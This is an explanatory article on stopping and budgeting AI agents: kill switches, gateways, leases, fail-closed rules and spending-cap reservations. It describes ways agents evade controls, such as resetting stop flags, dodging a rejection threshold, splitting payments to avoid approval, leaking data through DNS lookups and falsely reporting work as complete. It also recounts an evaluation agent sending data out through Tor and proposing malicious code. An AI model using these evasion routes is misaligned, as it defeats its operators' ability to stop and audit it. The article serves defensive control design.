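The gateway can't stop actions that don't need its keys. A script that is deleting files on the office computer will keep running after the gateway has refused every call, though a supervisor on that computer could end it. The agent may also find a password in an email and use that instead of the gateway's keys. So the gateway is stronger than the separate process in most respects, but an operator may need both.

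Controls on the network or the host machine cover these gaps. A firewall can block all of the machine's connections, including those that use a stolen password. Turning the machine off, directly or through a cloud provider, also ends any local script, along with everything else running on the machine. Neither measure can reverse a payment that the bank has already accepted. An agent may also reach systems its operator never meant it to use, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) discusses that attack.

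The invoice firm can use more than one stop. A cap in the harness can end ordinary runs that go on too long, and the gateway can stop runs if the harness fails. Someone should also know how to disconnect the computer.

### Changing a control and reading it

An agent that can change a control can defeat it by setting the stop flag back to "running" or the recorded spending back to zero. Even an agent that means no harm could delete the flag by accident while tidying up old files, and a gateway that treats a missing flag as permission would let it continue.

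Read access is harder to judge because the harm depends on what the limit measures. If the agent can read its $5 limit and spends $4.90, it has done what the firm wanted. The firm may even show the agent its remaining allowance so it can plan.

An agent's knowledge of a limit can do harm when the limit measures a warning sign rather than the thing the operator cares about. For example, the monitor stops a run after three ledger rejections in a row, which are a sign of bad data. An agent that knows this rule could follow every second rejection with an entry that the ledger is sure to accept, so the count would never reach three and the bad data would keep coming. It could do this without aiming to escape control, because avoiding a third rejection helps it finish a task such as processing forty invoices. Similarly, an agent that knows that payments above $1,000 need approval might split a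 payment of $1,200 in two.

Computer security has a long-standing principle against relying on secrecy, which this argument seems to favor. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principle open design in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A protection mechanism should still work when attackers know how it is built, and should depend only on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard and replace. *Protection of Information*, a summary of their principles, states that "security through obscurity" doesn't work.

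The principle applies well to agents because Docker, OpenAI and LangChain publish the documentation for their limits. A model may have learned it in training, and an agent with web search can look it up. An operator should assume that the agent knows that a gateway exists, what it checks and in what order, and should design the stop to work anyway.

The case for "cannot read" is therefore narrower than the case for "cannot change". A stop must not depend on the model reading a message, and the agent must never see the credential that sets the flag. Keeping the threshold for a warning sign secret is a sensible extra, especially if the operator changes it periodically, but the agent may still work it out from when its runs end. The firm should back the secret threshold with a limit that works even when everyone knows it. A cap of 40 ledger entries, for example, still binds an agent that has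 learned to avoid the third rejection.

### Wouldn't a well-trained model simply comply?

Better training in following instructions may well prevent most of the failures described here, and some evidence supports this. In Munirathinam's simulated task, Gemini stopped in all 20 runs without any enforcement. Claude Code obeyed the server's notice even when its prompt said the owner had authorised the visit, though Munirathinam tried this only twice. A current model might stop every time in the same tests.

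If a model stops in all of 100 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, if a firm tried to stop 1,000 runs, about 30 would continue. Anderson had a similar complaint about teams that tested computer security by trying to break in. A successful break-in revealed a flaw, but a failed attempt left the system's security unknown.

The tests may also be easier than real shutdowns. Munirathinam's agents were healthy, with short conversations, harmless tasks and no hostile text. Yue's agent had worked for weeks on a small inbox before the real one made it lose her instruction. If operators mostly stop agents that are confused or under attack, a compliance rate measured on healthy agents will be too high. The rate also applies only to the model tested, and a firm may switch to a cheaper one next month.

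Even a perfectly obedient model can't act on a message that hasn't reached it. If a tool is deleting 10,000 files, the harness may not call the model again until the tool has finished. A supervisor that can end the tool's process doesn't have to wait for that call.

If a model were trained to obey every stop request, any supplier could shut down the invoice agent by adding a halt line to an invoice. Tool results often contain text from strangers, and developers try to teach models not to follow instructions they find there, so a model that ignores a halt line in a command's output may be doing what it was trained to do. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could send the signal to manipulate an agent. The harness check has the same weakness, since it ends the run whenever the line appears in a tool result, regardless of who wrote it. An external flag avoids this if only the operator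 has the credential to set it.

A cooperative model is still useful because, when asked to stop, it can first finish a half-written ledger entry and report which invoices remain. It can't do this if it is cut off suddenly. The bookkeeper can ask it to stop, then set the flag if it hasn't stopped within 30 seconds. If the agent is deleting files, she should set the flag immediately, even though she won't get the report.

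## How is an out-of-band kill switch built?

Setting the flag only changes a value in a database. To stop the invoice agent, the operator needs separate mechanisms to make the gateway refuse the agent's next call, end the scripts it has started, and keep anything from restarting it five minutes later.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, gives similar advice in *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*. It published this interim advice on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, and formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports its warning that, besides stopping the agent's process, operators may also have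 to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the machines that run its model.

### The flag and the gateway

The flag is stored in a database on the operators' side of the trust boundary. The operators' accounts can write it, the gateway's account can only read it, and the agent has no account there. The invoice firm might keep three flags: one for tonight's run, one for the invoice agent in any run, and one for all the firm's agents. The gateway lets a call through only if all three are set to "running", so the bookkeeper can stop one run or everything by changing one flag.

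A stop should last until an operator lifts it, just as a factory's emergency button stays down until someone releases it. Suppose a monitoring program sets the flag after three rejected ledger entries. The rejections then end because the agent is no longer making entries. If the program cleared the flag whenever the rejections ended, it would restart the agent straight away.

The gateway has to check both model calls and tool calls. If it checked only model calls, a reply that arrived just before the stop could contain ten requests for ledger entries, and the harness would carry out all ten. If it checked only tool calls, the agent couldn't access the ledger but could keep calling the model and adding to the bill.

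The gateway can also check the flag again when the model's reply arrives, and discard the reply if someone has stopped the run in the meantime. The firm still pays for the reply, but the harness never receives the requests in it. Discarding the answer to a tool call achieves much less, because the ledger has already accepted the entry.

### Credentials, processes and the network

The operator should also revoke the ledger's key at the ledger, even though the gateway holds it, in case the agent has found a copy in an old settings file. Revoking a key doesn't always end the access it has already opened. NHIMG's *What should teams do when AI agent access needs to be cut*, a page from an industry group, warns that an agent may hold temporary passes and delegated access that outlast the operator's decision to stop it. Many services accept a signed pass until it expires without checking with the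 issuer that it is still valid, so an agent with a one-hour pass may have up to an hour left. According to Turner, the NCSC recommends the shortest workable lifetime for credentials and suggests using a proxy, a program that relays requests, to add credentials without showing them to the agent.

A supervisor program then ends the agent's processes from outside. On Linux and similar systems, it can send SIGTERM, a request to shut down that the program can ignore, or SIGKILL, which makes the operating system end the program without giving it a chance to respond. It is easier to stop every script the agent started if the operator runs the agent in a container, a closed-off group of processes that the system can end together.

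Cutting the network stops connections that bypass the gateway, but its effect depends on how the operator connected the agent. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. At level 1, the agent can reach the whole internet. At level 2, it can reach only an approved list of destinations, and at level 3, only the service that runs its model. At level 4, it has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the same closed environment.

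Level 4 contains the agent best, but the agent has no outside connection to cut, so the operator has to break the link between the agent and its model or turn off the machine. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises separating the agent, its supporting systems and its model where possible, which gives the operator a link to break.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to stop a real agent in July 2026, after the institute's monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team found that the agent had proposed a malicious code change to a public open-source project. AISI stopped the run and all related evaluations, and disabled internal access. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes what appears to be the same case as the most serious of 19 incidents in 10 test runs, and reports that the attempted attack failed.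 An approved list of destinations could have blocked Tor, but it would not have blocked the code change if the agent's task required access to the site that hosts the project.

### Sub-agents, queued jobs and restarts

Engineers usually try to make software hard to stop. According to *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they treat a single point of failure, a part whose loss would stop the whole system, as a serious design fault, and they even plan for someone pulling out the power supply. Shutting down a whole data centre may also fail, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight, because a distributed application may keep running elsewhere.

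Software that restarts crashed programs can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop unless it checks the flag. The operator should therefore set the flag before ending the process. If the operator ends the process first, the restart software may launch a new copy of the agent within seconds.

To cover sub-agents, the gateway can issue each one a credential with the parent's run number. One flag then stops them all, including any that start later. This doesn't work for another company's agent, such as a translation agent that the invoice agent uses. The firm can refuse calls from that agent, but only the other company can end the agent's process.

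Queued jobs need separate handling because they can run after the agent stops. Suppose the invoice agent has scheduled twelve payment reminders for seven the next morning. The mail system will send them even if the bookkeeper stops the agent at midnight. Each job should therefore carry its run number so that the mail system can check that run's flag just before sending the reminder. Checking only when the job is queued would miss the stop, because the flag was still set to "running" then.

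A payment waiting for human approval poses the same problem. If the bookkeeper stops the run at six and a colleague approves the payment at nine, the money still goes out. Stopping the run should cancel any pending approval requests.

### The record

The gateway writes one line in a log before it sends each call and another when the answer returns. A call with only the first line was still in progress at the stop, so the bookkeeper knows which ledger entries to check. The log should also record who set the flag and when, and which calls the gateway then refused. The agent's own report can't replace the log, because agents sometimes report work as complete when it isn't.

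Turner reports that the NCSC wants operators to keep the agent's transcripts together with logs of proxy activity and network traffic, and to make the logs unchangeable where possible. A hash chain can reveal tampering. Each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes the later fingerprints wrong. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all the fingerprints, so the operator should also store the latest one elsewhere.

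The table removes one layer at a time and leaves the others in place.

| Missing layer | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| A flag that only operators can write | The agent sets the flag back to "running" |
| A gateway check before every call | The agent keeps acting while the operator revokes keys and ends processes |
| Revocation of credentials | A copied key works from a machine the operator has overlooked |
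| Ending the process from outside | A script on the office computer keeps deleting local files |
| Cutting the network | A process the supervisor missed sends data out or uses a password from an email |
| Blocking sub-agents, queued jobs and restarts | The mail system sends the reminders at seven the next morning |
| The record | The agent stops, but nobody can tell which entries went through |

### A design for Kubernetes

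*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) combines most of these layers in a design for Kubernetes, the open-source system that many companies use to run programs across groups of machines, called clusters. The design is meant for agents that manage a cluster, for example by restarting a faulty service. Narasimha assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent and asks what the rest of the system would still prevent.

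In this design, the agent can reach the interface that controls the cluster only through a gateway, which passes the agent's requests to separate tool programs that hold the credentials. Network rules block all the agent's other connections except those on a short list.

The kill switch is a single action that revokes the agent's identity, reduces the number of running copies to zero, cuts the agent off from the network, and ends its sessions at the gateway. Reducing the number of copies to zero prevents restarts. Kubernetes keeps a set number of copies running and replaces any that die, so ending one copy without changing the number would only produce another. Some companies keep such settings in a file that another program applies automatically. In that case, the operator has to change the file too, or the program may restore the old number.

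When the number is reduced to zero, Kubernetes by default signals the agent to exit and waits up to 30 seconds before forcing it to stop. An agent that makes a call every three seconds could make ten more in that time, so there is good reason to end its gateway sessions first.

Narasimha argues that revoking the agent's identity and access to the gateway is enough to stop it, even if its program keeps running, because the agent has no other way to act. This argument is convincing for changes to the cluster but less so for model calls, which need not pass through the gateway in this design. The sample network rule lets the agent contact Amazon's model service directly, so it could keep generating text at the company's expense until its temporary credentials expire or the network cut takes effect.

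The same rule lets the agent look up the address of any website. An agent can leak small amounts of data by hiding them in the names it looks up, so the network cut must block these lookups too.

The four measures also leave some of the agent's work running. Any code it wrote runs in separate sandboxes with no credentials and usually no outside connection, so a leftover script can do little harm. A second agent that was delegated a task is a bigger concern, because it has its own identity and can continue. The operator has to stop it separately or give both agents the same run number.

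Narasimha tests the design only by reasoning through four imagined attacks and reports no measurements. The paper therefore gives a detailed plan but no evidence of how quickly a real agent would stop.

### Checking a flag, sending a signal, letting a lease expire

A stop can reach the agent in three ways. One is the method described so far, in which the gateway checks a flag before each call. This works wherever the agent is running, but it can't interrupt a local script that makes no calls.

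The operator can instead send a signal, such as a command to the supervisor on each machine to end the agent's processes. A signal can interrupt that script at once, but the operator needs an up-to-date list of machines and a working connection to each. An agent may start a sub-agent on a new machine just after the operator has compiled the list, so it is safer to block new starts first, send the signal, and then look for anything still running.

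A lease gives the agent permission to act for a fixed period, say 60 seconds, and a service on the operator's side keeps renewing it. To stop the agent, the operator ends the renewals. The permission then expires even if no message can reach the agent's machine.

The idea comes from the watchdog timer, a small circuit that engineers build into hard-to-reach machines such as spacecraft. The timer counts down, and the machine's program must reset it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, it stops resetting the timer, which then restarts the machine without anyone having to notice the fault or send a command.

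A runaway agent, unlike a frozen one, would keep resetting such a timer on time while it filled the ledger with duplicates. So the agent must not be able to renew its own lease. The renewal service should check that the flag reads "running" before it renews the lease.

The system that receives the agent's requests should check the expiry time, because an agent that controls its own machine can set back that machine's clock. A temporary credential for the ledger meets this requirement if the ledger refuses it after it expires. Narasimha's design has short-lived credentials of this kind, as well as human approvals that expire and apply only to one exact call.

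A lease can also match working hours. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are there to supervise. If the agent's credentials expire at six each evening, it can't continue overnight even if someone forgets to turn it off.

### Forty agents

Suppose an accounting company runs forty invoice agents, and each makes a call every 3 seconds. Together they make about 13.3 calls per second. To save time, the gateway keeps its own copy of the flag and refreshes it every 10 seconds. If an operator stops all forty agents just after a refresh, the gateway's copy stays out of date for 10 seconds, and about 133 more calls can pass. If the stop comes at a random moment, about 67 calls pass on average.

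Some calls are already in flight when the operator sets the flag. If each takes 2 seconds, they add about 27 calls (13.3 × 2) to the 133.

If the gateway reads the live flag before every call, it blocks all new calls once the kill switch is triggered, and only the 27 already in flight remain. This requires about 13 database reads per second, which an ordinary database handles easily. A read within the same data centre typically takes a few milliseconds, while a model call takes seconds, so a company of this size gains very little by keeping a copy of the flag.

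If the signal takes one second to arrive, the forty agents can make about 13 more calls. Suppose it misses two of them because their machines have lost contact with the operator, but they can still reach the ledger and the model without going through the gateway. Together they make 40 calls a minute, or 2,400 an hour, until someone notices. A 60-second lease limits them to 40 more calls in total.

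The table shows how many calls can start after the stop if the company uses only one method. It excludes the 27 calls already in flight.

| Method | Further calls by all forty agents | If the stop can't get through |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the flag, refreshed every 10 seconds | Up to 133 | No limit if the gateway keeps trusting an old copy |
| Live flag, read before every call | None | None if the gateway refuses calls when it can't read the flag |
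| Signal that takes 1 second to arrive | About 13 | No limit for any agent the signal misses |
| 60-second lease | Up to 800 | Up to 800 |

The lease is the slowest method when everything works, but its time limit stays the same when a stop command can't get through. The company can use all three methods. The live flag stops new calls, the signal ends local scripts, and the lease covers any machine that the other two fail to reach.

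A longer lease keeps healthy agents running through longer outages of the renewal service, but it also takes longer to stop them. If the lease lasts 60 seconds and the service renews it every 20, an agent stops between 40 and 60 seconds after the renewals are switched off, and healthy agents can continue through any outage shorter than 40 seconds. A ten-minute lease would carry them through an outage of more than nine minutes, but it would also let the forty agents make up to 8,000 calls after renewals stop.

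### When the control itself fails

The gateway needs a rule for when it can't read the flag. It can fail closed, refusing all calls until the flag is readable again, or fail open, letting them through. A gateway that keeps its own copy of the flag needs the same rule for when it can't refresh the copy. If it refuses calls once the copy is more than 60 seconds old, the copy works as a 60-second lease.

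Failing closed means that a database outage also stops agents that were working properly. A database that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. For forty agents working around the clock, that is about 350 hours of lost work, plus any harm from tasks that stop halfway.

Failing open is risky because outages and emergencies can have the same cause. Only about one stop in a thousand would fail because of an outage if the two were unrelated, but a shared cause can make failure more likely. Agents caught in a loop may overload the database that holds the flag, and an attacker who has taken over an agent has a reason to bring the database down. If the gateway fails closed, bringing down the database only stops the agents, which is usually much less harmful than keeping them running.

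Operators can make it rarer for an unreadable flag to stop healthy agents by keeping three copies of the flag on separate machines. A stop takes effect once it is written to two copies, and the gateway reads any two before each call, so at least one of the copies it reads contains the stop. The gateway treats any disagreement as "stopped". Healthy agents stop only if two copies fail at once. If each copy is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, two or more are down for about a minute and a half a year. The true figure will be higher, because copies may share a power supply or receive the same faulty update.

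Another option is to fail closed only for actions that could do harm. The company might let its agents keep reading invoices during an outage while the gateway refuses ledger entries and payments. But read access is safe only if the agent can't send anything out. Heaton points out that a hostile document can contain instructions to put private data into the next web address the agent visits, and the agent needs no write access to follow them.

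Narasimha applies the fail-closed rule to the cluster's own controls. The sample policy sets *failurePolicy: Fail*, which makes Kubernetes reject a request if it can't evaluate the policy. The policy covers only requests from the agents' accounts, so a fault in it shouldn't block human administrators.

### Commercial kill switches

Several companies now sell parts of this design. MuleSoft says its Agent Kill Switch is generally available and can stop a single request, a session, one agent, or everything in a customer's account. According to the company, the switch blocks a stopped agent at all of MuleSoft's model proxies, the gateways for calls to models, and makes neighbouring agents refuse that agent's requests. Each stop also leaves a hash-chained record of who ordered it and what it affected.

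Axios quotes MuleSoft's claim that the "kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". This claim is plausible for traffic through MuleSoft's own proxies, but the customer has to block any route that bypasses them.

MuleSoft also promises that one "Restore" command returns an agent to its exact state before the stop. It argues that operators will act sooner on a suspicion if a mistaken stop wastes only seconds. This is sensible, since hesitation adds to the damage. But the command restores only the agent, and a payment deadline may have passed while the agent was stopped.

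The security company CrowdStrike sells a rival kill switch as part of Falcon Guardian, which it introduced on 1 September (CrowdStrike, 2026). According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, an authorised administrator triggers the switch, which stops the agent, prevents it from relaunching on the chosen machines and bars it from the customer's network. An audit trail records each action.

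When TechRadar described the product, it could stop an agent only at the gateway. Support for stopping agents on the endpoint, the computer where the agent runs, was due "soon". That is a substantial gap for an agent that can run scripts on a laptop. CrowdStrike itself calls the endpoint the only place where a security product can see everything an agent executes.

TechRadar also names products from Straiker, JetStream Security and Trust3 AI. Trust3 AI's product can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. Neither MuleSoft's announcement nor TechRadar's article cites an independent test or a measured stopping time, so buyers have only the makers' claims about how well these products work.

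### Chips that need a licence

A lease can also be built into hardware. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". If the license lapsed, the chip and any AI system that depended on it would stop. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank considers them too easy to circumvent. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all such chips. In 2026, Axios still described the license as a proposal.

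Such a licence would involve the same trade-off as the 60-second lease, with far more at stake. A chip with a 30-day licence could keep running for up to 30 days after the authorities decided to stop it. A one-hour licence would reduce that delay to an hour at most, but a licensing service outage of more than an hour would stop every chip that relied on it, including those doing essential work for hospitals or banks.

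The licence is also too broad for the accounting company. One chip may serve many customers at once, so letting its licence lapse would stop their work along with the forty invoice agents. The licence is better suited to cases where a government wants to shut down a whole AI system and the operator can't or won't.

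## How can a spending cap hold when the price is known only after the call?

A gateway can refuse a call as soon as an operator sets the stop flag, because it only has to read a stored value. To enforce a spending cap, it needs the price of the next call, which depends on how much output the model generates. The provider reports that amount only after the call returns.

The gateway can calculate a call's maximum cost before sending it, because it can measure the prompt and providers let the caller limit the length of the reply. If the remaining budget covers the maximum cost, it also covers the actual cost.

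### Reserving the highest price

Suppose the invoice firm caps a run at $1.00, and the agent has already spent $0.93. The next call has 10,000 input tokens, and the gateway limits the reply to 4,000 tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, without caching, the input costs $0.04 and the reply costs at most $0.08. The gateway therefore calculates a maximum cost of $0.12 and refuses the call, because only $0.07 is left.

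A gateway that checks the total only after each call would allow this call, because the $0.93 spent so far is below the $1.00 cap. If the model then wrote 3,000 tokens, the call would cost $0.10 and the run would end at $1.03.

Earlier in the run, when enough money remains, the gateway sets aside the $0.12 before it sends the call. This reservation works like the hold a hotel places on a guest's card. When the reply arrives with its token counts, the gateway records the actual price of $0.10 and returns the other $0.02 to the budget.

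The rule also works when several calls are in flight. Let *B* be the budget, *S* the money spent so far and *R* the sum of all open reservations. The gateway sends a call with quote *q* only if

*S* + *R* + *q* ≤ *B*.

When the call returns with an actual price *c*, *R* falls by *q* and *S* rises by *c*. If *c* is never larger than *q*, this step can't increase *S* + *R*, so spending never passes *B*. If the connection breaks before the token counts arrive, the gateway should treat the whole reservation as spent, because the provider may still charge for the reply.

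When a call's quote is too high, a gateway can sometimes lower the reply limit instead of refusing the call. With $0.07 left and $0.04 needed for the input, it could limit the reply to 1,500 tokens and send the call. TokenOps, Microsoft's system for controlling the cost of agent runs, includes this option. However, the firm running the agent still pays for the shortened reply, and the agent can't use a tool request that is cut off partway.

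### When the real price exceeds the quote

The cap holds only if the quote is the highest possible price. According to Khan, this requires that the input estimate be high enough, that the provider enforce the reply limit and report usage truthfully, and that prices stay as the operator recorded them.

The gateway has to estimate the input before the provider counts it. One cautious method counts every byte of the request as a token, since a token normally covers at least one byte. Khan used this for models from OpenAI and Groq. With Anthropic's models, the true count reached 1.88 times the estimate on prompts with nested tool descriptions, so Khan doubled the estimate for those models. Providers can add their own text to a request, and a new way of splitting text into tokens could make even the doubled estimate too low.

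The reply limit matters most with models that reason before they answer. Khan puts the hidden reasoning at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible text, and warns that the reply limit doesn't cover it. If the call in the example produced 4,000 visible tokens and 20,000 hidden ones, it would cost $0.52 instead of the quoted $0.12. Khan applies this warning to all reasoning models, which is too broad, because the effect depends on which tokens the provider's limit counts. A limit on hidden and visible tokens together keeps the quote valid. If the limit covers only visible text, the operator also needs to set a separate limit on reasoning and include it in the quote.

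Usage reports can be wrong too. Khan cites four issues in one agent framework, Pydantic AI, that describe gaps or errors in usage data, and simulates underreporting by a provider. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 simulated runs went over the cap. When it reported a fifth, every run did, and average spending was 2.4 times the cap. The gateway can't detect this from its own records, which look correct. An operator who distrusts the reports can count every quote as spent and refund nothing, but the budget then runs out much sooner.

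Prices change, and some depend on how the provider handles the call. If the provider cached the whole prompt in the example and charged 25% more than the normal input price, the input would cost $0.05 and the correct quote would be $0.13. If a call may run three web searches at a cent each, its quote needs to include another three cents.

Some gateways reserve a rough estimate rather than the highest price. Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement*, the manual for one such gateway, gives a default reservation of $0.10 per request. That more than covers a short question, but if a run had exactly $0.10 left, the gateway would still accept the example call, and the run could end two cents over its limit.

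### Testing three kinds of limit

Khan compared step limits, cost checks after each call, and reservation on a task from the catalogue of overruns that makes an agent retry repeatedly. Each run had a cap of $0.0054, about half a cent. The step limits came from LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, another agent framework. Khan used a small cost-tracking program and LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, for the checks after each call. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the cap, usually over ten runs.

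| Limit | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 graph steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No completed runs |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost-tracking program, check after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM, check after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation with a coarse estimate | 70% | 168% | 153% |
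| Reservation based on the byte count | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The step limits worked as designed, but they restrict only the number of steps. CrewAI's limit of five kept GPT-4o-mini under the spending cap but let Claude Haiku 4.5 spend almost fourteen times the cap. An operator who tuned the step limit on GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper model, could not have relied on it to control spending on Claude Haiku 4.5.

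Checking after each call kept spending much closer to the cap. The checks allowed one call too many and then refused the next, so the overshoot was at most the price of that call. This is tolerable when calls are cheap, but a call with a million-token prompt can cost $4.33 at the Opus 5.5 prices, so spending under a $5 cap could reach $9.33. If a gateway checks only after each call, the operator can set its limit below the intended cap by the highest price of one call, as long as the agent makes only one call at a time.

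On two of the models, reservation with a coarse estimate did no better than checking afterwards, because the estimates were too low. When the reservation used the byte count, spending stayed below the cap in every run. The 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 means that the gateway refused the first call, so the agent did nothing. In a separate series without a cap, the same model stopped by itself after three steps, having spent 66% of the capped amount. The two series may not be fully comparable, but the reservation may well have blocked a run that would have stayed within the cap.

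Khan repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of two cents. Every other limit failed in all 30 runs, while reservation failed in none. But Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's replies, so each limit's 30 runs were nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation. A further test of reservation is more informative because it covered 160 runs on two models with different amounts of randomness. No run exceeded its cap or received an unwarranted refusal.

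These results come from a single-author preprint, and its author also wrote the reservation program that did best. The tests cover only retry loops on older models. The basic result is still credible because it follows from when each system checks the price, and because a four-line Python counter using the same estimate also stayed within the cap in all 30 of its runs. Khan's figures for LiteLLM may be out of date, since they come from around version 1.78 and Microsoft's references now list "spend reservation" among LiteLLM's documented features.

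### What caution costs

Khan's byte-based quotes averaged 6.2 times the actual price over 5,190 calls, with a median of 2.5 times. The gateway refunds the difference, but an excessive quote can block a call when the budget is nearly spent.

Khan saw this when adding reservation to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust. With a budget of five cents for 40 small tasks, the agent completed 22 and the gateway refused the other 18, with almost a cent unspent. The completed tasks had cost about 0.18 cents each, so the remaining money would probably have covered five more. But the quotes were more than five times the real price, so the remaining money was less than the quote for a single task.

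On a prepaid account, open reservations can also tie up money. Khan calculates that a company with 1,000 sessions a day, costing 50 cents each, would reserve a total of $3,000 over the day to spend $500. Each reservation lasts only as long as its call, so the amount tied up at any one time would normally be far smaller.

Better estimates reduce the problem. A version that learns from earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1 times the actual price. Asking the provider to count the tokens beforehand lowered it to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call. For the invoice agent, which needs about 80 calls, that adds between one and two and a half minutes. The delay hardly matters overnight, but a customer waiting in a chat window would notice it. An operator can also use the rough estimate while plenty of the budget remains, and ask for an exact count only when the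 rough estimate exceeds what is left.

Even an exact count of the input doesn't show how long the reply will be, so a realistic reply limit often lowers the quote more. If the invoice agent never needs more than 500 tokens to request a ledger entry, lowering the limit from 4,000 to 500 cuts the quote in the example from twelve cents to five. The gateway could then send the call with the $0.07 left in the budget.

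### Several agents spending at once

Suppose five sub-agents share a budget with $0.50 left, and each is about to make a call that costs $0.30. Each one checks the budget before any of the calls has been charged, finds $0.50 and sends its call. Together they spend $1.50, which is $1.00 more than they had.

Programmers call this a race condition. Quoting the highest price doesn't prevent it if all five checks run before the gateway has recorded any reservation. The gateway has to compare the quote with the budget and reserve the money in one operation that nothing can interrupt. Databases offer such operations, and within a single program a developer can use a lock, which makes the other sub-agents wait. The first sub-agent then reserves $0.30, and the $0.20 left is too little for any of the others.

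Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents sharing a budget of 0.060 cents. Each call cost 0.023 cents, so three calls cost 0.069 cents. The sub-agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs without a lock, but never with a lock and reservation. The repeats were again nearly identical, and Khan built the test to make the calls overlap. It therefore shows how the fault works but not how often it occurs in practice.

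The lock also had a drawback. Each quote was 0.031 cents and the budget couldn't cover two at once, so only one of the three sub-agents could make its call. If a second sub-agent had waited for the first one's refund instead of giving up, the budget would have covered its quote.

A lock can enforce a spending cap only if every process uses the same counter. Microsoft had a research agent that passed its findings to a summarising agent in a separate process. The run had a cap of $2, but each process kept its own count in memory, starting from zero, so the two agents could spend $4 while every check passed. This could happen even if they spent at different times. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into a shared ledger.

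By default, TokenOps avoids a network trip by checking a local copy of the count, then updates the shared ledger just after each call. Two agents that call at the same moment can therefore miss each other's spending. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call. A firm that wants a hard budget should use this setting, since it adds as little delay as checking the stop flag.

### Dividing the budget among sub-agents

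Another way to prevent the race is to give each sub-agent its own share before it starts. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, published in January, express the requirement as a conservation rule. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the amounts that *n* agents use and *B* is the budget for the whole system, then

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*.

The rule applies separately to each resource, such as money, tokens or web searches. It also applies at every level, so a sub-agent that starts its own sub-agents can pass on only part of its share.

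Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% of the budget for coordination and surprises, and dividing the rest among sub-agents equally, by expected workload, or by request. Suppose the invoice firm has $5 and reserves $0.50. If three sub-agents handle 20 English, 12 German and 8 French invoices, dividing by workload gives them $2.25, $1.35 and $0.90. If the German sub-agent finishes after spending $0.80, its remaining $0.55 returns to the common pool for the others to use.

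Dividing a budget among sub-agents can leave each with too little to make a call. When Khan divided the budget of 0.060 cents equally among the three sub-agents, each received 0.020 cents, less than the quote for one call, so none could start. With 0.100 cents, all three completed their calls. A shared pool avoids this problem, but the sub-agents may draw on it unevenly. In Khan's test with Rig, four sub-agents sharing one pool made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. If the sub-agent that made two calls had the most important task, the operator would have wanted to guarantee it a share.

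Dividing the budget correctly doesn't ensure that each agent stays within its share. Ye and Tan tested their system on 50 research topics, each with a researcher, an analyst and a reporter sharing 100,000 tokens. The shares never added up to more than the total, but one agent with a share of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it. The system could count a call's tokens only after the call, and Ye and Tan acknowledge that their contracts can't stop a single large call from breaking a budget. If the other two agents had used their full shares, the run could have reached 116,000 tokens. Reserving the maximum number of tokens each call could use before sending it would have prevented this overrun.

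Ye and Tan also report that contracts cut token use by 90% on 70 programming problems. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that may be due to chance. The token budget probably caused little of the reduction in token use, since it was 50,000 tokens and the average run under contract used about 3,500. The contracts also cut the review rounds allowed from six to three and told the agents how much they had left, and these changes are more likely causes.

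Khan's own solution uses the programming language to prevent the race. In Khan's Rust program, the compiler rejects any code that tries to copy a sub-agent's share or spend it twice, which protects against a developer forgetting the lock. However, most of the frameworks in Khan's catalogue use Python, which has no such check, and a correctly placed lock kept spending within the budget just as well.

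### Caps per account, per key and per run

Providers let customers limit spending on all or part of an account. Khan considers these limits stronger than anything in the customer's own software, because the agent's code can't bypass them. But if the invoice firm has an account limit of $500 a month and one agent uses it up on the second night, the firm's other agents stop too.

A cap on a key is narrower. LiteLLM issues its own keys in place of the provider's and records what each one spends, as its *Virtual Keys* explains. But ten runs may share one key and use up each other's money, or one run may use three keys and get three budgets. Microsoft built TokenOps to set budgets by run instead. Every call carries its run's number and counts against that run's budget, whichever agent, process or provider is involved.

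| Where the cap applies | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the firm spends with one provider | Spending with other providers, and which run caused the cost |
| Key | All calls made with that key | A run that uses several keys |
| Run | All calls that carry the run's number | A program that keeps starting new runs |

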